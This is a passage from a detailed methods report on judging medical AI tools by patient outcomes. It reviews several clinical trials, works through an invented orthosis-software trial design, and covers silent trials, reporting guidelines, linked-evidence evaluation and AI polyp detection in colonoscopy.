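Clustering may explain the change. Patients at the same hospital share doctors and habits of care, so 21,603 patients in 77 hospitals provide less information than 21,603 unrelated people. A rough calculation that treats every patient as unrelated reproduces the conference p value almost exactly. The published interval for vascular events is about 1.6 times as wide as this kind of calculation gives. Widening the interval for deaths by the same factor changes the p value from 0.007 to about 0.1. This is an inference, because deaths may cluster differently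 from strokes, but the *BMJ* result should still replace the claim of fewer deaths.

The main result has been more consistent. *GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2024), the American Heart Association's summary of the first presentation, reported a hazard ratio of 0.74 for vascular events at three months, and the final paper reported the same figure.

How the software prevented strokes is less clear. The researchers scored each hospital on how often patients received recommended care. The score was 91.4% with the software and 89.8% without it, so missed care fell by about a sixth, from 10.2% to 8.6%. If missed care caused every new event and all kinds of care mattered equally, events would also have fallen by a sixth, but they fell by a quarter. Some kinds of care matter much more than others, and the average doesn't show which ones improved. The software may also have led doctors to choose better drugs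 in ways the score doesn't measure.

Doctors in the software group also received training, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who describe the trial's design, call the intervention "multifaceted". The trial therefore tested the whole package and cannot separate the effect of the scan analysis from that of the treatment reminders. Staff knew which group their hospital was in, which could have affected how readily they recorded a minor second stroke. According to the BMJ Group, the researchers caution that differences in outpatient care after discharge may have affected the findings. A technology company was among the funders.

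### Electrocardiogram alerts in Taiwan

The trial that prompted Topol's article reported fewer deaths in the group whose physicians received AI alerts. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested software that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients at two hospitals. Physicians received the AI report, and a warning if the patient's risk was high, in one group but not the other.

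*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the comparison group died within 90 days, or roughly one fewer death for every 140 patients in the alert group. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99). The upper end of the interval is very close to 1, so a few more deaths in the alert group would have made the result non-significant.

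The deaths prevented were mainly among patients whose electrocardiograms the software rated as high-risk, where the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). This is fairer than TRICORDER's comparison of examined patients because the software, rather than doctors, identified the high-risk patients in both groups. The 31% lower hazard in high-risk patients would explain the whole 17% reduction if they accounted for about 55% of expected deaths (17 ÷ 31), which is plausible for a group selected for its high risk of death.

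HCPLive (2024) reports that high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, which may explain the benefit. It also reports that cardiac deaths in this subgroup fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. Closer monitoring is unlikely to cut deaths by more than 90%, and the wide interval for the hazard ratio (0.01 to 0.56) indicates that there were very few deaths, so chance has probably exaggerated the result.

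Nobody appears to have repeated the trial successfully. Taj and colleagues searched for studies up to May 2026, and this was still the only randomised trial in their review to show a reduction in deaths as its primary outcome. A related trial in Taiwan, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, used software that looks for a weakly pumping heart. According to Ong and colleagues' table of trials, it had 13,631 patients, and doctors with the software made 50% more new diagnoses of the condition. Mortality was 4.3% with the software and 4.5% without it, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). This shows that finding more disease need not lower mortality, at least in the short term. It does not directly contradict the trial that found fewer deaths, because a warning about one heart condition concerns fewer patients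 than a warning about the risk of death.

### Why the trials reached different results

The estimates of relative effect from GOLDEN BRIDGE II, the electrocardiogram trial and the AI Consult trial are much closer than one would expect, given that only the first two count as successes.

| Trial | Outcome | Rate without the tool | Total events | Follow-up | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
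| AI Consult | Treatment failure | 2.0% | 196 | 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| GOLDEN BRIDGE II | New vascular event | 3.9% | 736 | 3 months | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| Electrocardiogram alerts | Death | 4.3% | About 630 | 90 days | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Software for weakly pumping hearts | Death | 4.5% | About 600 | 30 days | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17) |

The simplest explanation for the wide interval in the AI Consult trial is that it recorded few events, about a quarter as many as GOLDEN BRIDGE II. This was partly because it had fewer patients and partly because failure was rare. Primary care clinics see many infections that clear up on their own, and 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, said in the University of Birmingham's announcement that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may produce only small changes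 in outcomes in such cases.

The number of events does not fully explain the trials' results. The trial of software for weakly pumping hearts had about 600 deaths but found no effect.

Medical AI also seems more likely to help patients when it leads to a proven treatment. Earlier trials had shown that the right drugs prevent second strokes, so the system in GOLDEN BRIDGE II only had to get those drugs to more of the right patients. In the Hypotension Prediction Index trials, anaesthetists acted on the warnings, but nobody had shown that raising blood pressure sooner protects the kidneys. There are exceptions. Heart failure has effective drugs, but TRICORDER did not increase diagnoses, let alone treatment. Deaths fell with the electrocardiogram alerts even though no single proven treatment went with them, but the fall was only just statistically significant.

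Low uptake explains TRICORDER's result better than AI Consult's. The first version of AI Consult ran only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The version in the trial ran automatically, so benefit was lost at the next step, when clinicians read good advice but followed only part of it. If partly following advice gives half the benefit of following it fully, which nobody has tested, clinicians achieved a little under half of the red alerts' possible benefit, and better adherence could roughly double the effect.

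Penda's clinics were also better than average before the trial began, which left less for the tool to correct. Korom and colleagues report that earlier automatic reminders, which did not use AI, had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to more than 90%. The first version of AI Consult had also been available since February 2024, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from it. Korom and colleagues saw signs of such learning in their own study. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

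The short follow-up is a weaker explanation. Fourteen days is too short to see the benefits of treating high blood pressure or diabetes, but clinicians with AI Consult did not diagnose or treat more high blood pressure than the others, so there was no extra treatment whose benefits a longer trial could have detected. In GOLDEN BRIDGE II, by contrast, patients left hospital with drugs to take for years, and the gap between the groups kept widening after the first results. Between the third month and the twelfth, another 1.1% of patients in the software group and 1.5% in the usual-care group had a new vascular event.

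## Designing an evaluation around patient outcomes

GOLDEN BRIDGE II recorded 736 new vascular events, and its software prompted treatments that earlier trials had shown to work. Researchers can plan for the number of events and the choice of treatments before they recruit anybody. *AI as an intervention*, a 2025 paper, recommends reasoning backward from the patient outcome when building a tool, and evaluators can plan a trial in the same order.

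In an invented example, a company sells software that films a stroke patient walking and recommends one of four springs for an ankle-foot orthosis. A group of stroke clinics wants to know whether patients fall less often when therapists have the software.

### The decision, the comparison and the outcome

The software helps the therapist decide which spring to order. If it recommends the spring the therapist would have chosen anyway, the patient gains nothing from the recommendation.

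The trial should compare the software's choice of brace with the therapist's usual choice. If the control group had no brace, the benefits of braces in general would look like benefits of the software. Patients in a third group could all get the same medium spring, and if they did just as well as the software group, the clinics would not need the software. Patients in every group should also walk for the camera, since the extra hour with a therapist might itself help them.

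The main outcome is whether a patient falls at least once in 12 months. A year includes a winter and gives patients time to adapt to the brace. Patients also recover during that year, so the protocol has to state whether the software will measure them again and change the spring.

Patients and professionals may not agree on which outcomes matter. Waterval, Koopman and colleagues (2025), in *A research priority setting for ankle-foot orthosis care in the Netherlands*, asked rehabilitation doctors, brace makers and brace users what researchers should study. The professionals gave high scores to research on how a brace's properties affect walking. The users wanted braces that were more comfortable and fit better into shoes, and the chance to try several first. None of the users' topics matched the professionals'. Only 88 people ranked the topics, and the users had multiple sclerosis or a neuromuscular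 disease, not a stroke, but the result is a good reason to ask stroke patients before choosing the outcomes. They might accept falls as the main outcome and want the researchers to record pain and comfort too.

### The orthosis trial in numbers

Suppose 45% of patients fall during the year under usual care, and the researchers expect the right spring to reduce that to 35% if everyone wears the brace. By the standard formula, the trial needs about 373 patients per arm.

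Some patients will not wear the brace. In the survey by Waterval and colleagues, 29 of 184 users had stopped using theirs altogether. If 60% of patients wear it enough to benefit, the expected difference shrinks to 6 percentage points (45% versus 39%), and the trial needs about 1,060 patients per arm.

The researchers also have to decide the smallest difference worth having, which is a value judgment, not a forecast. Suppose filming takes an hour of a therapist's time per patient, and the clinics would spend up to 17 hours to spare one person from falling. The smallest worthwhile difference is then 1 in 17, or about 6 percentage points, and the trial is just large enough to detect it. If only 40% of patients wore the brace, the difference would be 4 points, too small to justify the therapists' time however certain the benefit was. The AI Consult trial, which was too small to confirm a modest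 effect, shows the risk of planning around a larger one.

If the researchers randomise clinics instead of patients, the trial has to be larger still, because patients at the same clinic share therapists, local pavements and habits of care. The multiplier is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of patients per clinic, and the intracluster correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between clinics. At a fall rate of 45%, even an ICC of 0.02 means that a typical clinic's underlying rate is about 7 percentage points above or below the average. With 20 patients per clinic, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.02, or 1.38, and the trial needs about 1,460 patients per arm.

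Recruiting more patients at each clinic is an inefficient way to reduce the number of clinics:

| Patients per clinic | Design effect | Patients per arm | Clinics per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.38 | 1,460 | 73 |
| 50 | 1.98 | 2,100 | 42 |
| 100 | 2.98 | 3,150 | 32 |

With fewer than 22 clinics per arm, no number of patients would be enough.

These figures assume that therapists always order the recommended spring. If they do so for 80% of patients, the difference drops to 4.8 points and the trial needs about 2,290 patients per arm. Researchers must also allow for patients who move away or stop answering. Losing 15% of patients would raise the original 1,460 per arm to about 1,720. The analysis also needs a rule for patients who die without having fallen, because counting them as successes would make a brace that caused deaths look safer.

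Many of these inputs are guesses, but researchers can correct some of them during the trial. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* (Elzner, Pepić and colleagues, 2025) describes a blinded recalculation, in which statisticians look at the outcome rate in both arms combined partway through the trial, without knowing who is in which arm, and update the sample size. In simulations, this did not noticeably raise the risk of a false positive result.

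In the orthosis trial, the combined rate should be about 42%. If it turned out to be 30%, the sample size needed, before the design effect, would be about 910 patients per arm if the software still prevented falls in 6 patients out of 100. It would be about 1,790 per arm if the software still prevented the same proportion of falls. The protocol should state which assumption applies before anyone sees the data.

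### Following patients through records

Health records are the cheapest way to follow patients. Kelshiker and colleagues planned TRICORDER around coded diagnoses in pooled general practice and hospital records, so they could count outcomes among 1.5 million people without contacting them. This works for deaths, hospital admissions and fractures, but the result depends on what staff write down, as did the ratings of notes in the AI Consult studies.

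Most falls are never entered in a medical record, so the orthosis trial needs monthly diaries or phone calls, handled by someone who does not know which arm the patient is in. Counting only fractures would make the diaries and calls unnecessary but require far more patients. If 4% of patients break a bone during the year and the software cuts that to 3.1%, the same proportional reduction as from 45% to 35%, the trial needs about 6,600 patients per arm instead of 373. A sensible compromise is to ask patients about falls for a year, then use records to follow fractures, admissions and deaths for longer.

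The RACER-Knee trial similarly planned to combine questionnaires with routinely collected data. Its protocol, University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire's *Robotic Arthroplasty* (2023), scheduled the questionnaires at three, six and 12 months and again at two, five and ten years.

### Randomising patients, clinics or starting dates

Randomising individual patients needs the smallest sample, but in trials of decision tools it risks contamination. A therapist who sees the software's advice for half of their patients may learn from it and apply what they learn to the other half, which shrinks the difference between the arms.

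A cluster trial largely avoids this contamination but needs more patients because of the design effect. If therapists pass on a share c of the software's benefit to the comparison patients, an individually randomised trial needs 1 ÷ (1 − c)² times as many patients as it would without contamination. With a design effect of 1.38, randomising clinics takes fewer patients if the researchers expect c to be above about 15%.

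Cluster trials can be biased by how patients are recruited. Therapists usually know whether their clinic has the software before they invite a patient, and those who have it may invite the patients they think it will help. Having someone outside the clinic recruit patients reduces this bias. Trials can avoid it by counting every eligible patient in the records, as TRICORDER did with everyone registered at its practices.

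In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic starts without the tool, then clinics begin using it at randomly assigned times until all of them have it. Managers often prefer this design because no clinic misses out and the company can train a few sites at a time. The trial also compares each clinic with itself before and after it gets the tool, which reduces the loss of statistical precision from clustering.

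The danger is that anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the tool. Suppose a useless program reaches three groups of clinics in turn, while new balance classes everywhere reduce the share of patients who fall within three months of getting a brace:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Usual care | Software | Software | Software |
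| Group B | Usual care | Usual care | Software | Software |
| Group C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Software |
| Patients who fall | 30% | 27% | 24% | 21% |

The average is 28% across the six usual-care cells and 23% across the six software cells, so the software appears to prevent falls in 5 patients out of 100 although it does nothing. Statisticians can remove the trend by comparing clinics within the same period, but only if the trend is similar in all the clinics.

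A stepped-wedge design also fits the 12-month outcome badly. A patient who gets a brace in period 1 may still be in follow-up when the clinic starts using the software, and the therapist might use it to change the spring. An ordinary cluster trial is a better choice. If the company wants every clinic to have the software eventually, the comparison clinics can get it after the last patient finishes follow-up.

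### Randomising only patients whose results differ

When a trial compares two tests, most patients get the same result from both, so their treatment would be the same whichever test the doctor used. Researchers can give both tests to everyone and follow up only the patients whose results differ. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2013) worked out the statistics for this design in *Comparing diagnostic tests*. An earlier account, *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, gives an example in which the design was nearly four times as efficient as a conventional trial.

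The sample size falls by more in the earlier example of software whose new version raises sensitivity from 80% to 90%, where a conventional trial would need 80 million people. Of every 10,000 people tested, 200 are ill, and the new version finds 20 of them that the old version misses. If all of the example's 20 deaths per 10,000 occur among the ill, 10% of ill people die, so about two of the 20 extra people found would die without treatment. Acting on the new version's result would prevent 0.28 of those two deaths, lowering the risk from 10% to 8.6%. A trial of only such people would need about 6,700 per arm, or 13,400 in all. But they make up only one in 500 of those tested, so researchers would have to test about 6.7 million people to find enough of them. That is about a twelfth of 80 million, but still far too many for most studies.

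The two versions will also disagree about some healthy people, whose survival does not depend on which result the doctor follows. If the versions disagree about 1% of healthy people, 98 people join the 20. The trial then has to randomise about 43,000 people per arm, although the number tested rises only to about 7.3 million.

The FOAM study used this design to compare two tests for blocked fallopian tubes, an ultrasound with foam and an X-ray with dye, in women who were having difficulty conceiving. In planning a hypothetical follow-up trial, Elzner and colleagues calculated that among women whose results differ, 58% would have a successful pregnancy if doctors followed the ultrasound and 48% if they followed the X-ray. The trial would need 390 women with differing results in each arm. Since 8.4% of women would have differing results, 9,286 would need both tests. By the standard formula,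 randomising every woman to one test or the other would require about 111,000 women under the same assumptions.

The 8.4% is the smallest share of women whose results could differ, given the accuracy of the two tests. If the tests made mistakes independently, about 21% of women would have differing results, the gap between the arms would shrink to about 4 points, and the number of women tested would rise to about 23,000. A pilot study to measure how often the tests disagree is therefore worth doing before setting the size of the trial.

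Each patient must be able to have both tests, and neither test may affect the other. Software meets these conditions easily, since two programs can analyse the same scan. But *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* points out that staff know when a patient's results conflict, which could influence treatment and make recruitment harder. Patients with conflicting results may also differ from other patients, so the findings may not apply to everyone.

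*Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial design called random disclosure. Every patient has both tests, but chance decides which result the doctor sees, so the doctor never learns when the two conflict. Researchers can analyse everyone as randomised and then look separately at the patients whose results differed. Because a hidden result might show a cancer that the other test missed, the design is ethically defensible only when there is real doubt about whether acting on the extra results helps patients. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial.

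The orthosis trial can use the same idea. The therapist records which spring they would choose, and the software recommends one. If the two differ, a technician fits one of them, chosen at random. If they differ for half of the patients, the 6-point average difference comes entirely from that half, where it averages 12 points. The trial then needs about 255 patients per arm.

| Invented orthosis trial | Patients per arm | Patients assessed in total |
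|---|---|---|
| Individual patients randomised, everyone wears the brace | 373 | 746 |
| Individual patients randomised, 60% wear it | 1,060 | 2,120 |
| Clinics randomised, 20 patients each, 60% wear it | 1,460 | 2,920 |
| Only patients whose two springs differ, 60% wear it | 255 | 1,020 |

The last design needs about a third as many patients as the clinic trial, but it only compares the software's choice of spring with the therapist's. It cannot show whether therapists would take the software's advice, because patients are randomly assigned to one choice or the other. A company might reasonably run it first, and pay for the clinic trial only if the software's springs prove better.

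### Explaining a result of no benefit

Hot and colleagues give three reasons why a trial of a new test might find no benefit. The test may not be much more accurate than the old one, doctors may not make good use of the results, or the treatment may not work well. A trial that records only the final outcome cannot distinguish between these reasons. The 28-hospital trial of the Hypotension Prediction Index had this problem because the researchers did not record blood pressure during surgery.

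Researchers can avoid it by measuring each step of the test-treatment pathway in the same patients. In the orthosis trial, this is where bench tests, usability tests and wear sensors belong:

| Step | Measurement | What a poor result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Share of patients for whom the software and the therapist's written choice differ | The software rarely has anything to add |
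| Therapist's reading | Usability test before the trial, then a log of errors during it | The screen misleads therapists |
| Order | Share of recommendations that therapists follow | Therapists don't trust the advice |
| Brace delivered | Bench test of every brace on one rig | Patients got a different stiffness from the one ordered |
| Brace worn | Temperature sensor in every brace | Patients don't wear it |
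| Walking | Timed walk after six weeks | The spring doesn't change how patients walk |
| Outcome | Falls over 12 months | The change in walking doesn't prevent falls |

If every other measurement is good but patients still fall as often, the idea that spring stiffness prevents falls is probably wrong, and better software will not help. If the trial instead shows that patients did not wear the braces, it has not tested the idea.

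The clinics should bench-test braces on the same rig that the developers used when they built the software, because of the 27% median difference between rigs. Otherwise, if the software recommends 1.2 newton-metres per degree, the supplier may provide a brace that would measure differently on the developers' rig. Vaiciulis and colleagues list possible causes of the difference, including how the rig clamps the brace, where it places the axis of rotation and how fast it bends the brace.

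Both groups need the same measurements. A sensor may encourage people to wear the brace, so if only the software group had sensors, the researchers could mistake that effect for a benefit of the software. Even with sensors in both groups, patients may wear the brace more than they would in ordinary care.

The RACER-Knee trial is a good example of this design. Its protocol lists operation times, the alignment of the knee on scans and patients' adherence to rehabilitation as measures of process and fidelity, and it includes a separate study of how surgeons' performance changes with practice. With those measures, the researchers could show that the robot's extra precision had not helped patients.

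### Silent running and early live use

Before software affects anyone's care, a hospital can run it on real patients and hide the results from staff. Researchers call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a 2026 study in the UK's National Health Service, describes a system that read chest X-rays while radiologists could not see its output. The team reviewed the output afterwards to choose settings and prepare safety documents.

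In the orthosis example, the software would film patients for a few months while therapists prescribed as usual. The researchers would learn how often the camera fails, for example with patients who use a walking frame, and how often the software and the therapist choose different springs. The rate of disagreement largely determines how many patients the trial needs. Silent running cannot show whether therapists will follow the software's advice or whether the spring it recommends is better, because the therapists don't see the advice.

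Researchers have not yet agreed on how to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them, most of which reported mainly accuracy figures. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) adds that their methods and measures varied widely. Another 2026 review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, concludes that the silent phase is useful but not yet standardised. A team should decide in advance what to do if a hidden result reveals a danger that staff have missed.

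The next step after silent running is a small live study, in which clinicians see the tool's output and act on it. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, compare this stage to early drug trials. Researchers use this stage to find out whether the tool is safe, how long users take to learn it and how often it changes their minds. A comparison group is optional, since such studies are usually too small to measure a benefit.

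The learning period affects the main trial too. Users adjust their trust in a tool as they see it succeed and fail, and Vasey and colleagues point out that researchers need to understand this process to decide when to start collecting data. If therapists take about ten patients to get used to the software and each clinic has only 20, half of the results will come from therapists still learning to use it. Giving therapists practice cases before the trial avoids this problem.

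### Software updates during the trial

Developers may want to update the software during the orthosis trial, which lasts 12 months or more. Vasey and colleagues report mixed opinions on changing a tool during a study. In a small early study, repeated changes can improve the design, as long as the team makes them safely and reports them. In a large comparative trial, changes outside the protocol are questionable, and some researchers think they make the results impossible to interpret.

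The simplest rule is to freeze the version during the trial and fix only faults that could hurt someone. The company can keep developing a newer version outside the trial and run it on the trial's films without showing therapists the results. If the new version recommends a different spring for only 3% of patients, and therapists respond to it as before, the share of patients who fall can change by at most 3 percentage points. The real change would almost certainly be much smaller, since a different spring will rarely decide whether a person falls, so the trial's result would still apply fairly well. If the new version changed the recommendation for 40% of patients, it would be a different tool and need new evidence.

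If the researchers allow an update, they should record its date and keep recruiting to the comparison arm. They can then compare patients who had the new version with patients in that arm who joined at the same time. Comparing them with patients from the previous year would mix the effect of the update with the effects of anything else that had changed.

Freezing is harder with language models that another company owns. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, note that developers often update these models without publishing what changed, and that one name, such as GPT-4, covers several versions that perform differently. The same model can also behave differently on a public website than through a direct software connection, because the website may add hidden instructions.

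A model's settings can also change its accuracy. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers gave GPT-4o four emergency cases 250 times each at several values of "temperature", a setting that controls how much the answers vary. When the cases included physical examination findings, the accuracy of the leading diagnosis fell from 100% at the lowest temperature to 89.4% at a higher one. A trial team should therefore keep the model version, instructions and settings constant, and save every answer that clinicians see.

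### Harms and subgroups

Some harms in the orthosis trial would come from the brace, such as pressure sores. A spring that is too stiff can also push the knee forward as the heel lands, which might cause the falls the software is meant to prevent. Other harms would come from the software, for example if it mistook a walking stick for a leg. The protocol should state what happens when a film is unusable (most simply, the therapist chooses the spring) and keep those patients in the analysis. The researchers should ask the same questions about harms in both arms, because therapists who are wary of new software may report more problems with it.

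An average benefit can hide harm to a minority. Suppose the software lowers the risk of falling by 8 percentage points among 90% of patients but raises it by 15 points among the other 10%, who use walking frames. The trial would show an overall reduction of 5.7 points, and a clinic that looked only at that figure would keep using the software for the patients it harms.

Subgroup results are easy to misread. If researchers test ten independent subgroups and the software has no effect in any of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant effect. Detecting a 6-point difference in benefit between two equal subgroups would also take about four times as many patients as detecting a 6-point benefit overall. The researchers should name a few subgroups beforehand, with a reason for each, and treat the results as warnings to follow up. Error rates are easier to compare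 between subgroups, because the team can check the software's measurements for every patient without waiting for falls.

Hot and colleagues suggest a subgroup analysis that is particularly useful for decision tools. Acting on a new test's result may help when the test changes a positive result to a negative one, but not when it changes a negative result to a positive one. In the orthosis trial, the researchers could separately analyse the patients for whom the software recommends a stiffer spring than the therapist did and those for whom it recommends a softer one. If only the stiffer recommendations help, clinics can ignore the softer ones.

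### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers should disclose. Three of them cover AI tools at different stages:

| Document | Guideline for AI tools | Current general guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Report of an early live study | DECIDE-AI (2022), 27 items | None needed, though one for the study's design may also apply |
| Protocol of a randomised trial | SPIRIT-AI (2020) | SPIRIT 2025, 34 items |
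| Report of a randomised trial | CONSORT-AI (2020), 14 added items | CONSORT 2025, 30 items |

DECIDE-AI is Vasey and colleagues' guideline for reporting early-stage clinical evaluations of AI decision support systems. The EQUATOR Network's catalogue of reporting guidelines still lists the 2022 version. Ten of the guideline's 27 items would apply to most studies. The other 17 are specific to AI and include changes to the system during the study, its errors, how often users disagreed with it and how they learned to use it. The group left out trust and whether users can understand the system's reasoning, because researchers have no accepted way to measure either.

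Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) set out CONSORT-AI in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. Under this guideline, researchers should report which version of the software they tested and whether it changed, how they handled poor or missing input, how the output contributed to decisions, and what errors the software made. The guideline does not cover systems that keep learning during a trial.

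CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI add to general guidelines that have since changed. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* added seven items and a section on open science. EURETINA's *New CONSORT 2025 statement has announced an expanded checklist* quotes the advice that researchers should no longer use the 2010 version. According to NDORMS, a University of Oxford department, SPIRIT 2025 puts more emphasis on harms, on describing the intervention and on involving patients. Ko and colleagues were still using the 2020 CONSORT-AI items as their benchmark in October 2026, so for now a trial team has to combine the older AI items with the newer general checklist. The general checklists focus on trials that randomise individuals to two groups. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of dog-assisted interventions* notes that cluster and stepped-wedge trials have separate extensions.

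Few researchers follow the AI items fully. Ko and colleagues checked 74 reports of randomised trials of generative AI in medicine. Only 23% fully reported the AI version and 36.5% fully reported errors, and none fully described how the researchers handled poor or missing input. Nine reports cited CONSORT-AI. The grading was strict, since a report had to answer every question under an item to count. Some items also fit chatbots badly. For example, a "poor quality" typed message from a patient is harder to define in advance than a blurred scan. Ko and colleagues argue for an extension that covers instructions, settings and the means of access.

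Vasey and colleagues warn that a study can follow a reporting guideline and still be unsound. A trial could report every item in CONSORT-AI while measuring only how quickly therapists choose a spring.

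## Estimating patient benefit without a randomised trial of the tool

Health services often have to decide whether to buy a tool before anyone has run a trial like the one for the orthosis software. Evaluators then estimate the benefit indirectly, using methods that each replace part of the trial with an assumption. They can combine accuracy figures with results from trials of the treatment that follows, simulate what happens to patients over many years, or use health records to make the comparison a trial would have made.

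### Linked evidence

A linked evidence evaluation combines separate studies of how accurate a new test is, whether its results change doctors' decisions and how well the resulting treatment works. The earlier calculation that a rise in sensitivity from 80% to 90% would mean 0.28 fewer deaths per 10,000 people is a small example.

Australia's Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC), which advises the government on funding tests, proposed the linked evidence approach in 2005 and still gives evaluators technical guidance on it (MSAC, 2024). Merlin, Lehman and colleagues (2013), in *The "linked evidence approach" to assess medical tests*, examined the committee's evaluations of tests for 89 clinical uses and found that 96% relied on linked evidence in some form.

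As with the software that reads stroke scans, the method works only if the people who test positive resemble the patients in the treatment trials, a condition that Merlin and colleagues call transferability. This condition is least likely to hold when a new tool finds more disease than the older test, because the trials recruited patients whose disease the older test could detect.

Staub, Lord and colleagues give the example of blood clots in the lung in *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes*. CT scans find milder cases than the older lung scan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drugs cut deaths from 10% to 2% in trials and cause serious bleeding in 2% of patients. Treating 100 patients then prevents eight deaths and causes two serious bleeds. If the milder cases have only a 1% risk of death, the same proportional reduction prevents 0.8 deaths per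 100 patients, while the drugs still cause two serious bleeds. An evaluator who applied the trials' figure of eight deaths prevented to the milder cases would overstate the benefit tenfold.

Evaluators reported difficulties with the method in 22 of the 89 evaluations. Of these 22, 41% had an imperfect reference standard, and in 18% a more accurate test had found a different range of disease. Software that chooses a brace has no reference standard, so there is no accuracy figure to link to patient outcomes.

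About a third of the evaluations stopped at doctors' decisions, usually because the treatment was already well established for the same kind of patient. *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes* notes that this shortcut works only if the test improves accuracy and the changed decisions improve health. A tool that led doctors to prescribe more drugs would do well in a study of changed decisions even if the extra prescriptions were wrong.

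### Decision models

The benefit of preventing cancer can take a decade to appear, and few trials of a new tool last that long. A decision model simulates those later years. One common type, a microsimulation, creates imaginary people one at a time. For each year of each person's life, it uses random numbers to determine whether a polyp appears, grows or turns into cancer, and whether the person dies of something else. The modellers run the simulation on the same population with and without the tool and compare the totals.

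CISNET (2025), a US network of cancer modellers, describes a bowel cancer model with separate parts for demography, the natural history of the disease and screening. Natural history is especially hard to get right, because doctors remove most of the polyps they find and so rarely see how polyps develop untreated. Small errors in the yearly rate also add up over time. If 1% of untreated large polyps turned into cancer each year, about 10% would do so within ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰), compared with 26% at a rate of 3% a year.

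### AI polyp detection in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes polyps, small growths that occasionally turn into cancer. Detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous.

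Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues' *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* gives the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's position on the software, based on a review of 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. They also found harmless polyps in more patients, 34.0% against 28.8%. None of the trials measured bowel cancer or deaths from it.

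The BMJ, working with a group that develops guidelines, therefore commissioned a microsimulation of people aged 60 to 69, which Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025) report in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence*. These are the results for people whose screening test is a colonoscopy:

| Per 10,000 people over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
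|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |
| Serious bleeding | 19 | 20 | 1 more (9 fewer to 11 more) |

For each cancer prevented, about 58 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 98,000 people per arm, followed for ten years, to detect the modelled fall in cancers, and about 550,000 per arm to detect the fall in deaths.

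In the model, the benefit was smaller for people who have a colonoscopy after a stool test, with five fewer cancers per 10,000 (577 instead of 582). The increase in follow-ups was also smaller, at 82 per 10,000, because more than half of these people would need a follow-up anyway.

The modelled fall in cancers depends on an observed link between doctors' detection rates and their patients' later cancers, and that link is well documented. *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) covers an analysis of more than 420,000 Dutch colonoscopies, in which patients of doctors outside the top fifth for adenoma detection had roughly two to three times the risk of a bowel cancer more than four years later.

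The main uncertainty is whether the link between higher detection and patient benefit also holds for AI. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), clinical experts argue that detection probably rose in the pre-AI studies because doctors improved their technique and saw more of the bowel. Software marks what the camera already shows and does not expose hidden areas. Detection is therefore an uncertain surrogate here, because a good marker of a doctor's skill may not predict the effect of a new tool.

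A rough calculation shows where the model's 11 prevented cancers would have to come from. In the trials, doctors with AI found 0.22 more adenomas per colonoscopy, or 2,200 per 10,000. About 100 of these were advanced adenomas, which are larger or look more dangerous under the microscope. An expert told NICE's committee that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 millimetres become cancer. If the other 2,100 were all that small, removing them would prevent at most about two cancers. The other nine would have to come from the 100 advanced adenomas. That is possible, because about ten of them would become cancer within ten years at a rate of 1% a year. However, the interval for the extra advanced adenomas runs from 100 fewer to 200 more per 10,000 colonoscopies, so the trials have not established that AI finds more of them. But a broader count that included advanced serrated polyps, another precancerous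 type, rose from 11.5% of patients to 12.7%.

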